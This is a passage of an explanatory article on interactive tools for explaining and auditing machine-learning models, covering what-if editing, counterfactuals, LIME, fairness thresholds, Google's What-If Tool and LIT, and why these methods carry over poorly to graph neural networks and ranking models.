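# Interactive visual tools for explaining and auditing machine-learning models on graphs and rankings

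## What is visual analytics of a learned model, and what is a what-if question?

In visual analytics, a person analyses data by working with a computation through linked interactive graphics. The term took hold in 2005, when a research centre at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States led a panel that drew up an agenda for the field. In *Walking the Path*, Wong, Rose and colleagues (2016) quote the panel's definition of visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) gives a more practical description of a process that alternates between automatic analysis and interactive charts. An algorithm builds a model from the data, and a chart displays the result. The analyst looks for anything odd, changes a parameter or the algorithm, and runs the analysis again, to catch misleading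 intermediate results before anyone builds on them.

VisMaster's applications dealt with large datasets, such as climate simulations and the traffic on a university's computer network. In work on machine learning, the object of study is often the model itself, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 papers of this kind from ten years of the IEEE VIS conference, the main venue for visualisation research. Classification, which means sorting cases into categories, was by far the most common task, at 43.5% of the papers. Fewer tools exist for models that work on networks of linked items or that rank items, and some of the standard techniques do not suit these models.

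### The model as a function

For these tools, a trained model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside f until its outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and anyone who can run the model can give it an x that never occurred in any dataset and see the output.

The simplest input is a row of features, such as a person's age, education, weekly working hours and capital gains from census data. The output is a class, here "earns at least $50,000 a year" or "earns less". It usually comes with a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off such as 0.5 determines the class from that score. A vector-space model treats each case as a separate list of feature values, so editing one person's age does not change anyone else's result.

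A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are scientific papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. A graph neural network can predict each paper's subject from the paper's own features and those of the papers linked to it. It may label a paper with a vague title "genetics" because that paper cites three papers on genetics.

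A ranking model puts a set of items in order. Suppose a housing site scores three flats at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and lists them from highest to lowest. If the third flat's rent falls and its score rises to 0.8, it moves to second place, and the flat previously second drops to third even though nothing about it has changed. A ranking can also be based only on the links between items, as PageRank does with web pages.

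### A session with linked charts

An analyst usually sees a model through several charts on one screen. Coordinated views are charts of the same data in which a selection made in one appears in all the others. Roberts (2007), in *State of the Art*, names brushing as the principal technique, in which the user marks elements in one chart and the software highlights them in every linked chart. Nearly all machine-learning tools offer some form of selection, which Xing and colleagues found in 90.2% of the papers they examined.

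*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser-based program for inspecting language models. When a user selects a cluster of points on a map of the dataset, the program recalculates the table of accuracy figures for that cluster alone. It also has a confusion matrix, a grid of true classes against predicted ones in which all the errors lie off the diagonal. The user can pick out the cases behind one type of mistake by selecting an off-diagonal cell.

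*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a session with 500 people from a US census dataset and two models, a neural network and a simpler linear classifier, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. A scatterplot sets one model's score against the other's, so people for whom the scores agree lie near the diagonal. The analyst clicks on a point away from the diagonal. The models put this person in opposite classes, so one of them must be wrong, and the tool can colour the points by correctness to show which. A panel beside the plot lists the person's feature values, including a capital gain of $3,411. The network's score for the higher bracket is 0.336. When the analyst changes the capital gain to $20,000 and runs the model again, the score rises to 0.991, and the network's predicted class now matches the linear model's.

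A perturbation is a deliberate change to a model's input or to part of the model, such as editing a number, deleting a word or removing a node from a graph. What-if analysis consists of making perturbations and observing how the output changes. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, contrast it with passive observation, which records a model's ordinary running without disturbing it and which they regard as the usual case. Of the 542 papers on visualisation and trust in AI counted in Chatzimparmpas (2025), *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 87 dealt with what-if hypotheses, which is consistent with that view.

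### Counterfactuals, attributions and surrogates

"What if" is one of several kinds of question people ask about a model. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of such questions and discussed it with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. A "why" question is about the reasons behind a prediction. A "how to be that" question is about what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction. It reverses "what if", because the user fixes the output and looks for the input.

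The answer to a "how to be that" question is a counterfactual, a case close to the one under study for which the model gives a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered the loan with £45,000. In general, a counterfactual statement lists the actual values of some variables, replaces them with new values while all other variables stay constant, and reports the score that would have resulted. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but judging its size requires a measure of distance, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely share a scale. The data don't determine whether a year of age is a bigger change than £1,000 of income.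 Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give several diverse counterfactuals rather than a single one that is supposedly the closest.

In the census session, the two directions of questioning gave different results. Raising the capital gain raised the score, as expected. Yet the most similar person whom the network placed in the higher bracket had a capital gain of $0, was slightly younger and worked longer hours. Wexler and colleagues traced this to an odd pattern in the network, in which a small capital gain indicates a low income but a gain of zero does not. The first edit accurately showed the effect of one change from one starting point, but an analyst who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that a higher capital gain always raises the score.

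Feature attribution explains a model's output by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get positive weights, and the absence of fatigue counts as evidence against flu. Several methods compute such scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

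A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate another, so that people can inspect it instead of the original. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe the usual method, which is to train a decision tree or a set of rules to reproduce the complex model's predictions. The approach relies on fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation reproduces the behaviour of the model it explains. Approximations leave out corner cases, and Liao and Varshney report a long-standing dispute over whether people should use them at all where a directly readable model would do. In their view, the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Diagnosing a fault precisely may require the causal chain, while approximate rules may be enough for predicting what the model will do next.

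A decision tree that imitates a whole model is a global explanation because it describes the model's behaviour across all inputs. The weights for one flu patient are a local explanation because they describe a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against mistaking one for the other, since a feature that matters greatly overall may be irrelevant to a given patient, and vice versa.

Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on a model that the analyst can query but not inspect. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes a routine common to such methods: sample some data, alter it, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as the features a neural network's hidden layers have learned, so it has to change when the type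 of model changes. In Chatzimparmpas's count, 395 of the 542 papers treated the model as a black box and 165 used its internals, with some doing both.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), Ribeiro and colleagues' own method, combines several of these ideas by using a local surrogate to turn many perturbations into an attribution. For a text classifier, it works as follows.

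1. Take the message to be explained, x, and make many variants of it by deleting words at random.
2. Run the classifier on every variant z and record the output f(z).
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance between texts and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. A variant at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance about 0.02.
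4. Fit a linear model g, limited to a small number of words, that makes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², as small as possible. Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the variant kept.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. A large positive coefficient for a word means that keeping the word tends to raise the classifier's score among texts close to this one.

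Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separates newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the held-out test messages. For one message, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The high test score was therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would do on messages from elsewhere.

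Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If f bends sharply even close to x, no linear model will fit it well. And an explanation that only records whether patches of an image are present cannot show that a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro". LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same message draw different variants and can return different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this sampling because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

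A single what-if edit avoids this problem because it involves no second model. The 0.991 in the census session came directly from the network. *Methods Overview* concludes that counterfactuals are better than LIME for justifying individual decisions, since LIME is itself a kind of model placed on top of the first. However, a single edit shows the network's output only for the values tested, as the capital gains example showed.

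### Explanation, audit and the world outside the model

An explanation helps someone understand how a model behaves, while an audit judges that behaviour against a standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with rules fixed in advance. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) adds that the organisation under audit must answer for what the auditors find, and warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to a faulty system. Published practice is looser. According to the review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), most AI audits in the literature lack an external auditor, and over half of the documents never specify the auditor's role. In this looser, more common sense, an audit is a systematic check of a model for errors, instability or unequal treatment, whoever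 carries it out. Interactive tools can help with such checks, but they cannot make an auditor independent or hold an organisation accountable.

Tenney and colleagues' work on a classifier of film reviews contains a small example of each activity. They searched the dataset for the word "not" and found that the model had classified all 56 matching sentences correctly, a modest but systematic check. They then deleted "not" from one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", and the prediction became strongly positive. That edit helps to explain one output but doesn't test the other 55 sentences. The 56 correct answers alone don't show whether the model was using the word "not" at all.

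Visual analytics and what-if questions both concern the model. *Methods Overview* describes a process in which people capture the world as data, an algorithm learns a model from the data, and an explanation method works on the model. A what-if question belongs to the third step. Wachter and colleagues write of a system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality", and their counterfactuals require no knowledge of what causes what. The difference between the model's beliefs and reality may matter little for the refused borrower, because the model's output is the decision, and a higher income would have changed it. It matters a great deal when the model predicts something that happens independently of it.

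Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, describes a rule-based model of the risk of dying from pneumonia that had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. The pattern in the records was real, because people with asthma tended to seek help sooner, and doctors, who considered them to be in great danger, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. An analyst who switched "asthma" from no to yes would see the predicted risk fall, which correctly describes the model's behavior. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could harm patients whom intensive treatment had been protecting. Caruana thought that a neural network trained for the same task had probably learned the same pattern, and that even with that pattern removed, it might contain others that the rules had not revealed. A what-if tool exposes such a pattern only if somebody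 tries the edit that reveals it.

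## How does a what-if tool for tables and text work?

Trying many edits is slow if each one needs its own code. Google's What-If Tool, released in September 2018, removes most of that coding for models that take a table of features. Wexler and colleagues designed it to need only a trained model and a sample of data. It runs in a browser, either in a programming notebook or inside TensorBoard, the dashboard for Google's TensorFlow machine-learning library. Notebook users can connect a model built with other software by supplying a Python function that takes cases and returns predictions.

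The charts work on data held in the computer's memory. This suits analysts who are not allowed to send sensitive records to a remote server, but it limits the size of the dataset. An ordinary laptop can handle a table of about 100,000 rows with 10 to 100 features, or about 2,000 small images.

### Plotting and editing cases

The main screen displays each case as a dot or a thumbnail image. The analyst can set its position, colour and group by any feature, by the model's score or by whether the prediction was correct. These few controls produce many standard charts. Grouping by true and predicted class gives a confusion matrix, and grouping by age band gives a histogram. Grouping by two features at once, such as sex and race, can reveal errors concentrated in a particular combination, which grouping by either feature alone would not show.

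A separate tab charts the distribution of every feature. In the census data, 90% of people have a capital gain of exactly zero, and a small number have gains of up to $100,000. Wexler and colleagues use this imbalance to explain why the network treated a gain of zero differently from a small one. The chart also helps an analyst judge an edit before making it. For example, raising someone's capital gain to $20,000 moves that person into a range with few other people.

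After an edit, the panel shows the new score and the size and direction of the change. The analyst can also delete a value, replace an image, or duplicate a case to keep the original beside its variants.

### Finding the nearest case with a different prediction

The tool can also search for a counterfactual. Given a selected case x, it looks through the loaded data for the closest case y that the model places in a different class. By default, the distance is a sum with one term for each feature:

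d(x, y) = Σⱼ dⱼ(xⱼ, yⱼ)

For a numeric feature, dⱼ is |xⱼ − yⱼ| / sⱼ, where sⱼ is the feature's standard deviation across the dataset. If the standard deviation is 14 years for age and 12 hours for the working week, someone 7 years younger who works 6 hours more a week is at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For a categorical feature, dⱼ is 0 if the two values match, and otherwise it is the probability that two cases from the dataset share a value for that feature. The analyst can replace the plain sum (the L1 norm) with the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). TensorBoard's release notes also list a later option to supply a different distance function.

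Dividing by the standard deviation puts years and dollars on one scale, though only by convention. For a categorical feature, a difference adds the probability that two random cases have the same value. This is 0.5 if the feature has two equally common values, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. The search therefore favours neighbours that differ in features with many possible values.

### Partial dependence plots and model comparison

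An edit tests one new value, whereas a partial dependence plot covers a whole range. For a single case, the tool varies feature j, holds all the other features at their recorded values, and plots f(v, x₋ⱼ) against v, where x₋ⱼ stands for the features left alone. Statisticians usually call this line an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. They reserve "partial dependence" for the average of such lines over all n cases:

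PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

Wexler and colleagues use "partial dependence" for both the individual lines and their average, and the tool draws both. The average can hide differences between people. If longer working hours raise the score by 0.2 for half the people and lower it by 0.2 for the other half, the individual lines slope in opposite directions but the averaged line is flat.

The odd pattern from the census session appears as a dip at small gains in the network's line for capital gain, while the linear model's line moves in only one direction. The default settings could easily miss such a dip because the tool evaluates a numeric feature at ten evenly spaced values from its minimum to its maximum. With a range of $0 to $100,000, the second value is about $11,000, so a dip confined to gains of a few thousand dollars would fall between the first two points. The analyst can enter a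 narrower range by hand.

When the analyst loads two models, the same charts show results for both. After retraining a model, the analyst can find the cases where the old and new versions' predictions differ most, then compare the two versions' partial dependence lines to see which feature affects the new predictions differently.

### Setting thresholds for two groups

The threshold that turns a score into a class does not have to be 0.5. In the What-If Tool, the analyst can enter a cost ratio (how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative), and the tool finds the best threshold for the loaded data. At the default ratio of 1, this is the threshold with the highest accuracy. For cancer screening, the analyst might weight a missed cancer much more heavily than a false alarm.

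The tool can also give each group its own threshold, either from the cost ratio alone or to satisfy one of three fairness criteria:

- Demographic parity requires the model to give the positive decision to the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate in each group, meaning the share of truly positive cases that get the positive decision.
- Equal accuracy requires the same share of correct decisions in each group.

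The definition of equal opportunity above comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). Wexler and colleagues cite that paper, but their summary describes equal opportunity in terms of the share of correct predictions among cases *predicted* positive, which is a different quantity.

These criteria can require different thresholds even in a small dataset. Suppose a lender scores ten applicants from each of two groups and approves everyone at or above the threshold.

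| Group | Scores of applicants who would repay | Scores of applicants who would not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |
| B | 0.75, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves five people in group A, including four of the six who would repay, and makes seven correct decisions out of ten. If the lender keeps that threshold for group A and varies the one for group B, the results for group B are as follows.

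| Threshold for group B | Approved | True-positive rate | Correct decisions | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 10 | Equal accuracy |
| 0.4 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 8 of 10 | Equal opportunity |
| 0.3 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 10 | Demographic parity |

At 0.4, applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, but the lender approves 50% of group A and only 30% of group B. At 0.3, the approval rates match, but the lender approves all the applicants in group B who would repay and only two-thirds of those in group A. This happens because a group's approval rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of the group who would repay, TPR is the true-positive rate, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-repayers whom the lender approves. Here p is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. If the true-positive rates are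 equal, the approval rates can match only if the false-positive rates differ by enough to offset that gap.

In the census data, where far more men than women have high incomes, demographic parity raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women. The tool calculates such thresholds but offers no basis for choosing between criteria. It fits the thresholds to the sample the analyst has loaded, which can be small. Group B, for example, has only three good borrowers, so changing the decision for one of them changes the group's true-positive rate by 33 percentage points.

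### Who used the tool and what they found

Wexler and colleagues report three cases of real use. In one, a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 cases and a production model that predicts a number. After editing several cases by hand, the researcher looked at the partial dependence plots and saw that the line for one supposedly important feature was flat for every case. A bug that had gone unnoticed for some time was preventing that feature from reaching the model in production.

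A software engineer, also at a large technology company, compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's later value on a health measure from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the training data and traced the difference to code that had swapped the first and last measurements, so a model trained on that data learned to predict the earlier value from the later one. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data.

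In the third case, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a linear classifier on Boston police records of more than 150,000 street stops to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. For many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, apart from the date and time. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than age, sex or race, which they had not expected. The search did show that changing the officer could change the model's prediction. But if they used the default distance, a different officer added almost nothing to the distance between two stops, because that feature has so many values. The search would then tend to return such cases whether or not the officer was the strongest influence.

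The students also compared racial groups for equal opportunity and concluded that Asian people were at a significant disadvantage and Black people at a slight one. In their data, however, a "true positive" is a person the police searched, as the model predicted. The comparison therefore measures how well the model reproduces police decisions for each group, not whether the searches were justified.

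The two bugs are stronger evidence because anyone could check them in the code, but all three cases are success stories selected by the tool's own developers. The developers' other studies served mainly to improve the design. Over 15 months, they worked with four teams and eight individuals at their company, who talked aloud through their first session, used the tool in their jobs for two to three weeks and then gave interviews. They later held a workshop with five novices and another at Harvard with more than 70 participants. None of this work compared people who had the tool with people who did not, as a controlled experiment on understanding would.

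The studies did change the developers' plans. The developers had hoped to reach journalists and activists, but the tool required a trained model and a dataset, so its actual users were students, data scientists and other people with some experience of machine learning. In an early version, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the dots in a linked chart, and users found the constant movement confusing. The developers replaced the dots on that screen with confusion matrices and error curves.

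### From tables to text

Sentences have no columns to edit, so a tool for text needs other ways to change the input. In the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), a browser-based program for inspecting language models, users can rewrite a sentence by hand or have the software generate variants. The generators Tenney and colleagues list include one that substitutes words, such as "terrible" for "great", one that translates a sentence into a second language and back to obtain a paraphrase, and one that looks for small changes that make the model fail. LIT records which sentence each variant came from, so the user can compare the two side by side.

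LIT must also handle models whose outputs range from a class to a whole paragraph. Each model and dataset comes with a short description of its field types, such as "text segment" or "class probabilities", and LIT displays only the charts that suit those types.

Tenney and colleagues used LIT to look for gender bias in a model that works out which person a pronoun refers to. Each test sentence mentions a worker by occupation, such as a technician, and another participant, such as a customer. The team selected sentences in which the pronoun refers to the worker and fewer than 25% of people in the occupation are women. The model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% of the time for female ones. This gap is stronger evidence of bias than the result of a single edit because it covers a whole group of sentences.

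In another case, they investigated why a model that summarises news had written that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 training examples most similar to the model's internal state at the word "by". These contained "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times, which suggests that the model was repeating a familiar phrase. Confirming this would require retraining the model without those examples.

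LIT has since taken over much of what the What-If Tool did. Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group built both tools. According to its version history, *Releases*, version 0.4 added early support for tables and images, partial dependence plots and separate thresholds for groups. It also added a generator that makes minimal changes to a table row to reverse the prediction. In version 0.5, the developers changed "Language" to "Learning" in LIT's name and raised the practical limit from about 10,000 examples to 100,000. Version 1.1 added a display of how each earlier part of a text influenced the words a generative model then produced.

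### Are the two tools still maintained?

The What-If Tool is no longer supported. TensorBoard's *Releases* state that version 2.12.3, from May 2023, redirected the "unsupported What-If Tool plugin" to the "supported" LIT. The What-If Tool was last released in October 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *what if tool*. A newcomer could easily miss this. In June 2026, TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still explained how to use the dashboard without any warning, and LIT's website, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*, recommends the What-If Tool for general-purpose models. The code remains public, but users have to fix any conflicts with newer software themselves.

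LIT is still available and nominally supported, but there is little sign of new development. Its latest release, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), came out on 20 December 2024. PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the package's page on the main index of Python software, still listed that version as current in November 2026. PAIR's GitHub page shows an update to LIT's code on 20 February 2026, but the group updated three other projects the same day, so this may have been routine maintenance. The project's own description is "under active development by a small team", but Tenney and colleagues used the same words in 2020.

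### Sensitivity across all inputs

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) divides what-if analysis into three types. Sensitivity analysis changes an input to see how the outcome changes, goal seeking looks for inputs that would produce a desired outcome, and importance analysis identifies the most influential inputs. The What-If Tool supports sensitivity analysis through edits and goal seeking through counterfactual search, but it has no built-in measure of each input's overall importance.

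SAInT, a program that Schuler (2025), in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis*, describes, provides one. It also trains the models itself. The user loads a table and chooses the inputs and the output. SAInT then trains several models, selects the one with the lowest error and calculates two Sobol indices for each feature. These indices measure how much of the variation in the model's output Y is due to the feature Xⱼ:

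- The first-order index, Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]) / Var(Y), is the share due to the feature on its own.
- The total index, E[Var(Y | X₋ⱼ)] / Var(Y), also includes the feature's interactions with others.

The gap between a feature's total and first-order indices shows how much of its effect comes from interactions with other features, which a partial dependence plot can miss. Suppose Y = X₁X₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The partial dependence line for X₁ is flat and its first-order index is 0, but its total index is 1 because changing the sign of X₁ always changes the sign of Y. When the user clicks on a case, SAInT explains it with LIME or SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

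Schuler demonstrates SAInT on records of 891 *Titanic* passengers, with a model that predicts who survived. LIME's explanations of two passengers gave the most weight to class and sex. Across all inputs, however, the most important features were class, age and the number of siblings or spouses aboard, and sex was less important. Local and global results can legitimately differ, but the calculation may also be responsible. SAInT stores sex as two yes-or-no columns, "male" and "female", and the standard form of the method varies each column independently. If SAInT does the same here, many of its simulated passengers are both male and female, or neither.

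### Edited cases that could not exist

The same problem affects ordinary edits. One of Schuler's examples is a 19-year-old man who travelled in third class. If an analyst changes his class to first but not his fare, he becomes a first-class passenger with a third-class fare. The model will still return a score, but the training data included no one like him, so it did little to determine what that score should be.

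Models that agree on all real data can give different answers to a what-if question. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every row of the data, and three models compute x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. Their outputs are identical for every real case, so no accuracy test on such cases can distinguish them. If an analyst raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged, the first model's output rises by 1, the second's stays the same and the third's rises by 2. Each result correctly describes its model but doesn't show how the model treats people who could exist.

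How much impossible inputs matter depends on the question. The flat line that exposed the production bug would have been just as informative with them, because the output of a model that never receives a feature can't change with that feature. But realistic cases are needed to support a claim that first-class passengers had better chances *because of* their class. Averaged partial dependence plots are especially likely to include unrealistic cases, since they combine every value of a feature with every row, including the highest fares with third-class passengers.

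Wexler and colleagues point out that Prospector, an earlier tool of the same kind, assumes that features are unrelated, whereas their own tool can group cases by several features at once. But this grouping only helps with real cases. Hand edits and partial dependence plots still change one feature and hold the rest fixed, even when the features are correlated.

The What-If Tool's counterfactual search avoids the problem by returning only recorded cases. However, the nearest one may differ in many features, especially in a small dataset, which makes it hard to tell which difference changed the prediction. Other programs generate new cases instead. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes one, DECE, which explores counterfactuals that need not occur in the data. Another is DiCE, an open-source library. Its documentation recommends small changes to few features, with several different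 routes to the same outcome. According to COLA's *Counterfactual Explainers*, DiCE also lets users control which features may change, so an analyst can rule out a counterfactual that makes someone younger.

Such limits rule out individual impossible changes, but they don't ensure that the features are consistent with each other. Preferring few changes can make this problem worse, because a search that changes only the class keeps the old fare, which may not match the new class. A common remedy is to penalise generated cases that lie far from the training data. This requires a good estimate of where the data lie, which is hard to get when there are many features.

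Accumulated local effects are a standard alternative for plots. The method divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it calculates how much the model's output changes when the feature moves from one end of the interval to the other. It then averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages along the range. Each case's value changes only within its own interval, so a third-class passenger never receives the highest first-class fare. These edits are smaller but can still be unrealistic. If two features are perfectly correlated, even a tiny change to only one of them produces a combination not found in the data.

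The most demanding remedy is to update the features that depend on the edited one. If the analyst moves a passenger to first class, the program also raises the fare, using a causal model of how fare depends on class. The result describes a plausible passenger, but it no longer isolates the effect of class, and it is only as good as the causal model, which somebody has to supply. The choice of remedy also depends on available software. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) note in *counterfactuals* that researchers have proposed a growing number of methods for generating counterfactuals, but that only a few have implementations, and these have widely varying requirements.

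## Why do these tools not carry over directly to graphs and rankings?

When an analyst changes one *Titanic* passenger's fare, the model's predictions for the other 890 stay the same. Tools for tables and text depend on this independence, which does not hold for a graph neural network or a ranking.

*Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2020) claimed that visual tools for explaining AI mostly served classification, clustering and outlier detection on vectors of features. It said visualisation researchers had not studied graph-based learning enough, especially algorithms that rank the nodes of a graph, even though commercial search relies on these algorithms.

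### Counting the tools

Xie and colleagues supported this claim with five example papers rather than a count. In *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) later sorted 143 papers from 2016 to 2022 by the type of the model's input data and by what the tool does with that data.

| Type of data | Papers that display individual cases | Papers that compare one case before and after a change | Papers that create new cases by direct editing |
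|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 32 | 9 | 6 |
| Sequences, such as text | 45 | 13 | 2 |
| Images and other grids | 47 | 8 | 5 |
| Graphs | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The zero is a slight undercount, because the sample omits Xie and colleagues' own tool, which removes nodes from a graph. Wang and colleagues also searched only six visualisation journals and conferences. Still, the difference between graphs and the other types is too large for a few missing papers to explain.

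*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 67 systems for deep neural networks. Of the 40 that show feature attributions, 15 handle text, 12 images, 9 time series and 4 a mixture of data types. None of the 40 handles graphs, though a tool for graph neural networks (GNNs) appears in another category.

The 542 papers in Chatzimparmpas's overview support the claim less clearly. Supervised classification accounts for 288 and outlier detection for 174, but clustering without labels accounts for only 69, not many more than the 55 on predicting a number. None of the overview's 119 categories is for graph models or rankings, so it cannot show how rare work on them is. Counting charts of networks is not a reliable measure either, because a node-link diagram, which draws dots joined by lines, may show the layers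 of an ordinary neural network. In Wu and colleagues' sample of 128 papers up to 2024, these diagrams made up 103 of the 1,000 routes they traced from a model to a chart and its purpose.

The gap has narrowed for GNNs. When Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote *GNNLens*, they knew of little visual work on explaining these models and named one similar tool, CorGIE. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite two more, GNNAnatomy and GNNFairViz, in their paper on *GNN101*, a browser-based teaching tool. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025) lets an analyst edit a graph and see how the prediction changes. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) helps developers of Earth-system models find faulty links in a graph and measure how the trained model uses the graph. In February 2026, Khan, Ke and colleagues gave a conference tutorial on usable explanation systems for GNNs.

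That list is still short. *Can Graph Neural Networks be Adequately Explained?* (Li, Wang and Yan) describes research on explaining models of graph data as "still in its infancy" compared with work on images and text. None of the surveys counts ranking tools separately, so it is harder to say how far the gap has closed for rankings.

### Linked cases and message passing

In a vector-space model, the output for case i is f(xᵢ), where xᵢ holds that case's own features. In a GNN it is fᵢ(X, E), where X holds the features of every node and E is the list of edges. The network combines the two by message passing. In the general form that Jin and colleagues give, layer k computes a new value for node i from the values in the layer before:

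xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = C( xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, A{ φ(xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, xⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) : j ∈ N(i) } )

N(i) is the set of i's neighbours. The function φ produces a message from each neighbour, A pools the messages, and C combines the result with the node's own value. A must give the same result whatever the order of the messages, for example by adding them up, because a node's neighbours, unlike pixels or words, have no natural order. Jin and colleagues point out that most visual tools for neural networks assume regular data such as images and text, which makes them hard to apply to GNNs.

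The simplest version takes a plain average. Suppose a node has one feature, with the value 0.4, and its three neighbours have the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The model puts a node in class 1 if the average over the node and its neighbours is at least 0.5. The average is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.575, so the node is in class 1. If the analyst removes one of the neighbours with the value 0.9, the average falls to (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.467 and the node switches to class 0, even though its own feature has not changed.

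The What-If Tool's counterfactual search would handle this badly. Suppose the graph contains another node with the value 0.4 that is in class 0 and whose only neighbours have the values 0.9 and 0.1. The search would return this node at a distance of zero because its features match the first node's exactly. The analyst would see two identical cases in different classes, with nothing to explain the difference.

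A plot of the output against the node's own feature is also less informative than it would be for a table. With all three neighbours present, the first node stays in class 1 until its feature drops below 0.1. Without one of the 0.9 neighbours, its feature must be at least 0.5 to stay in that class. Each plot is correct for only one set of neighbours.

Real GNNs weight the messages. A graph convolutional network, one of the most popular kinds, divides the message from j to i by √(deg(i) × deg(j)), where deg is the number of links a node has. If the analyst cuts a link between j and some third node, deg(j) falls and j's message to i becomes stronger, although i and its links have not changed. Graph attention networks instead learn how much to weight each neighbour.

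### How far a change spreads

One layer of message passing carries information across one link, so k layers carry it across k links. For example, three nodes in a chain, A–B–C, have the values 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a two-layer network averages each node's value with its neighbors' values at each layer. C ends up with 0.358. If the analyst lowers A's starting value to 0.3, C's result drops to 0.258, even though no link joins A and C. A panel that displays only the edited node's new score would not show the change in C.

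PageRank repeats its calculation until the scores settle, so a change can travel much further. When Xie and colleagues removed a person ranked only 312th from a Facebook network of 734 people, 644 others changed position in the ranking.

The usual overview of a dataset is a projection, which hides the routes along which such changes spread. It reduces many features to two coordinates and is meant to place similar cases close together, so two linked nodes with different features can end up on opposite sides of the chart. Drawing the links on top soon makes the chart unreadable. The Facebook network, for example, has 74,254 links, or about 202 per person. Jin and colleagues instead place a separate drawing of the graph beside the projections and coordinate the views.

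### The number of possible edits

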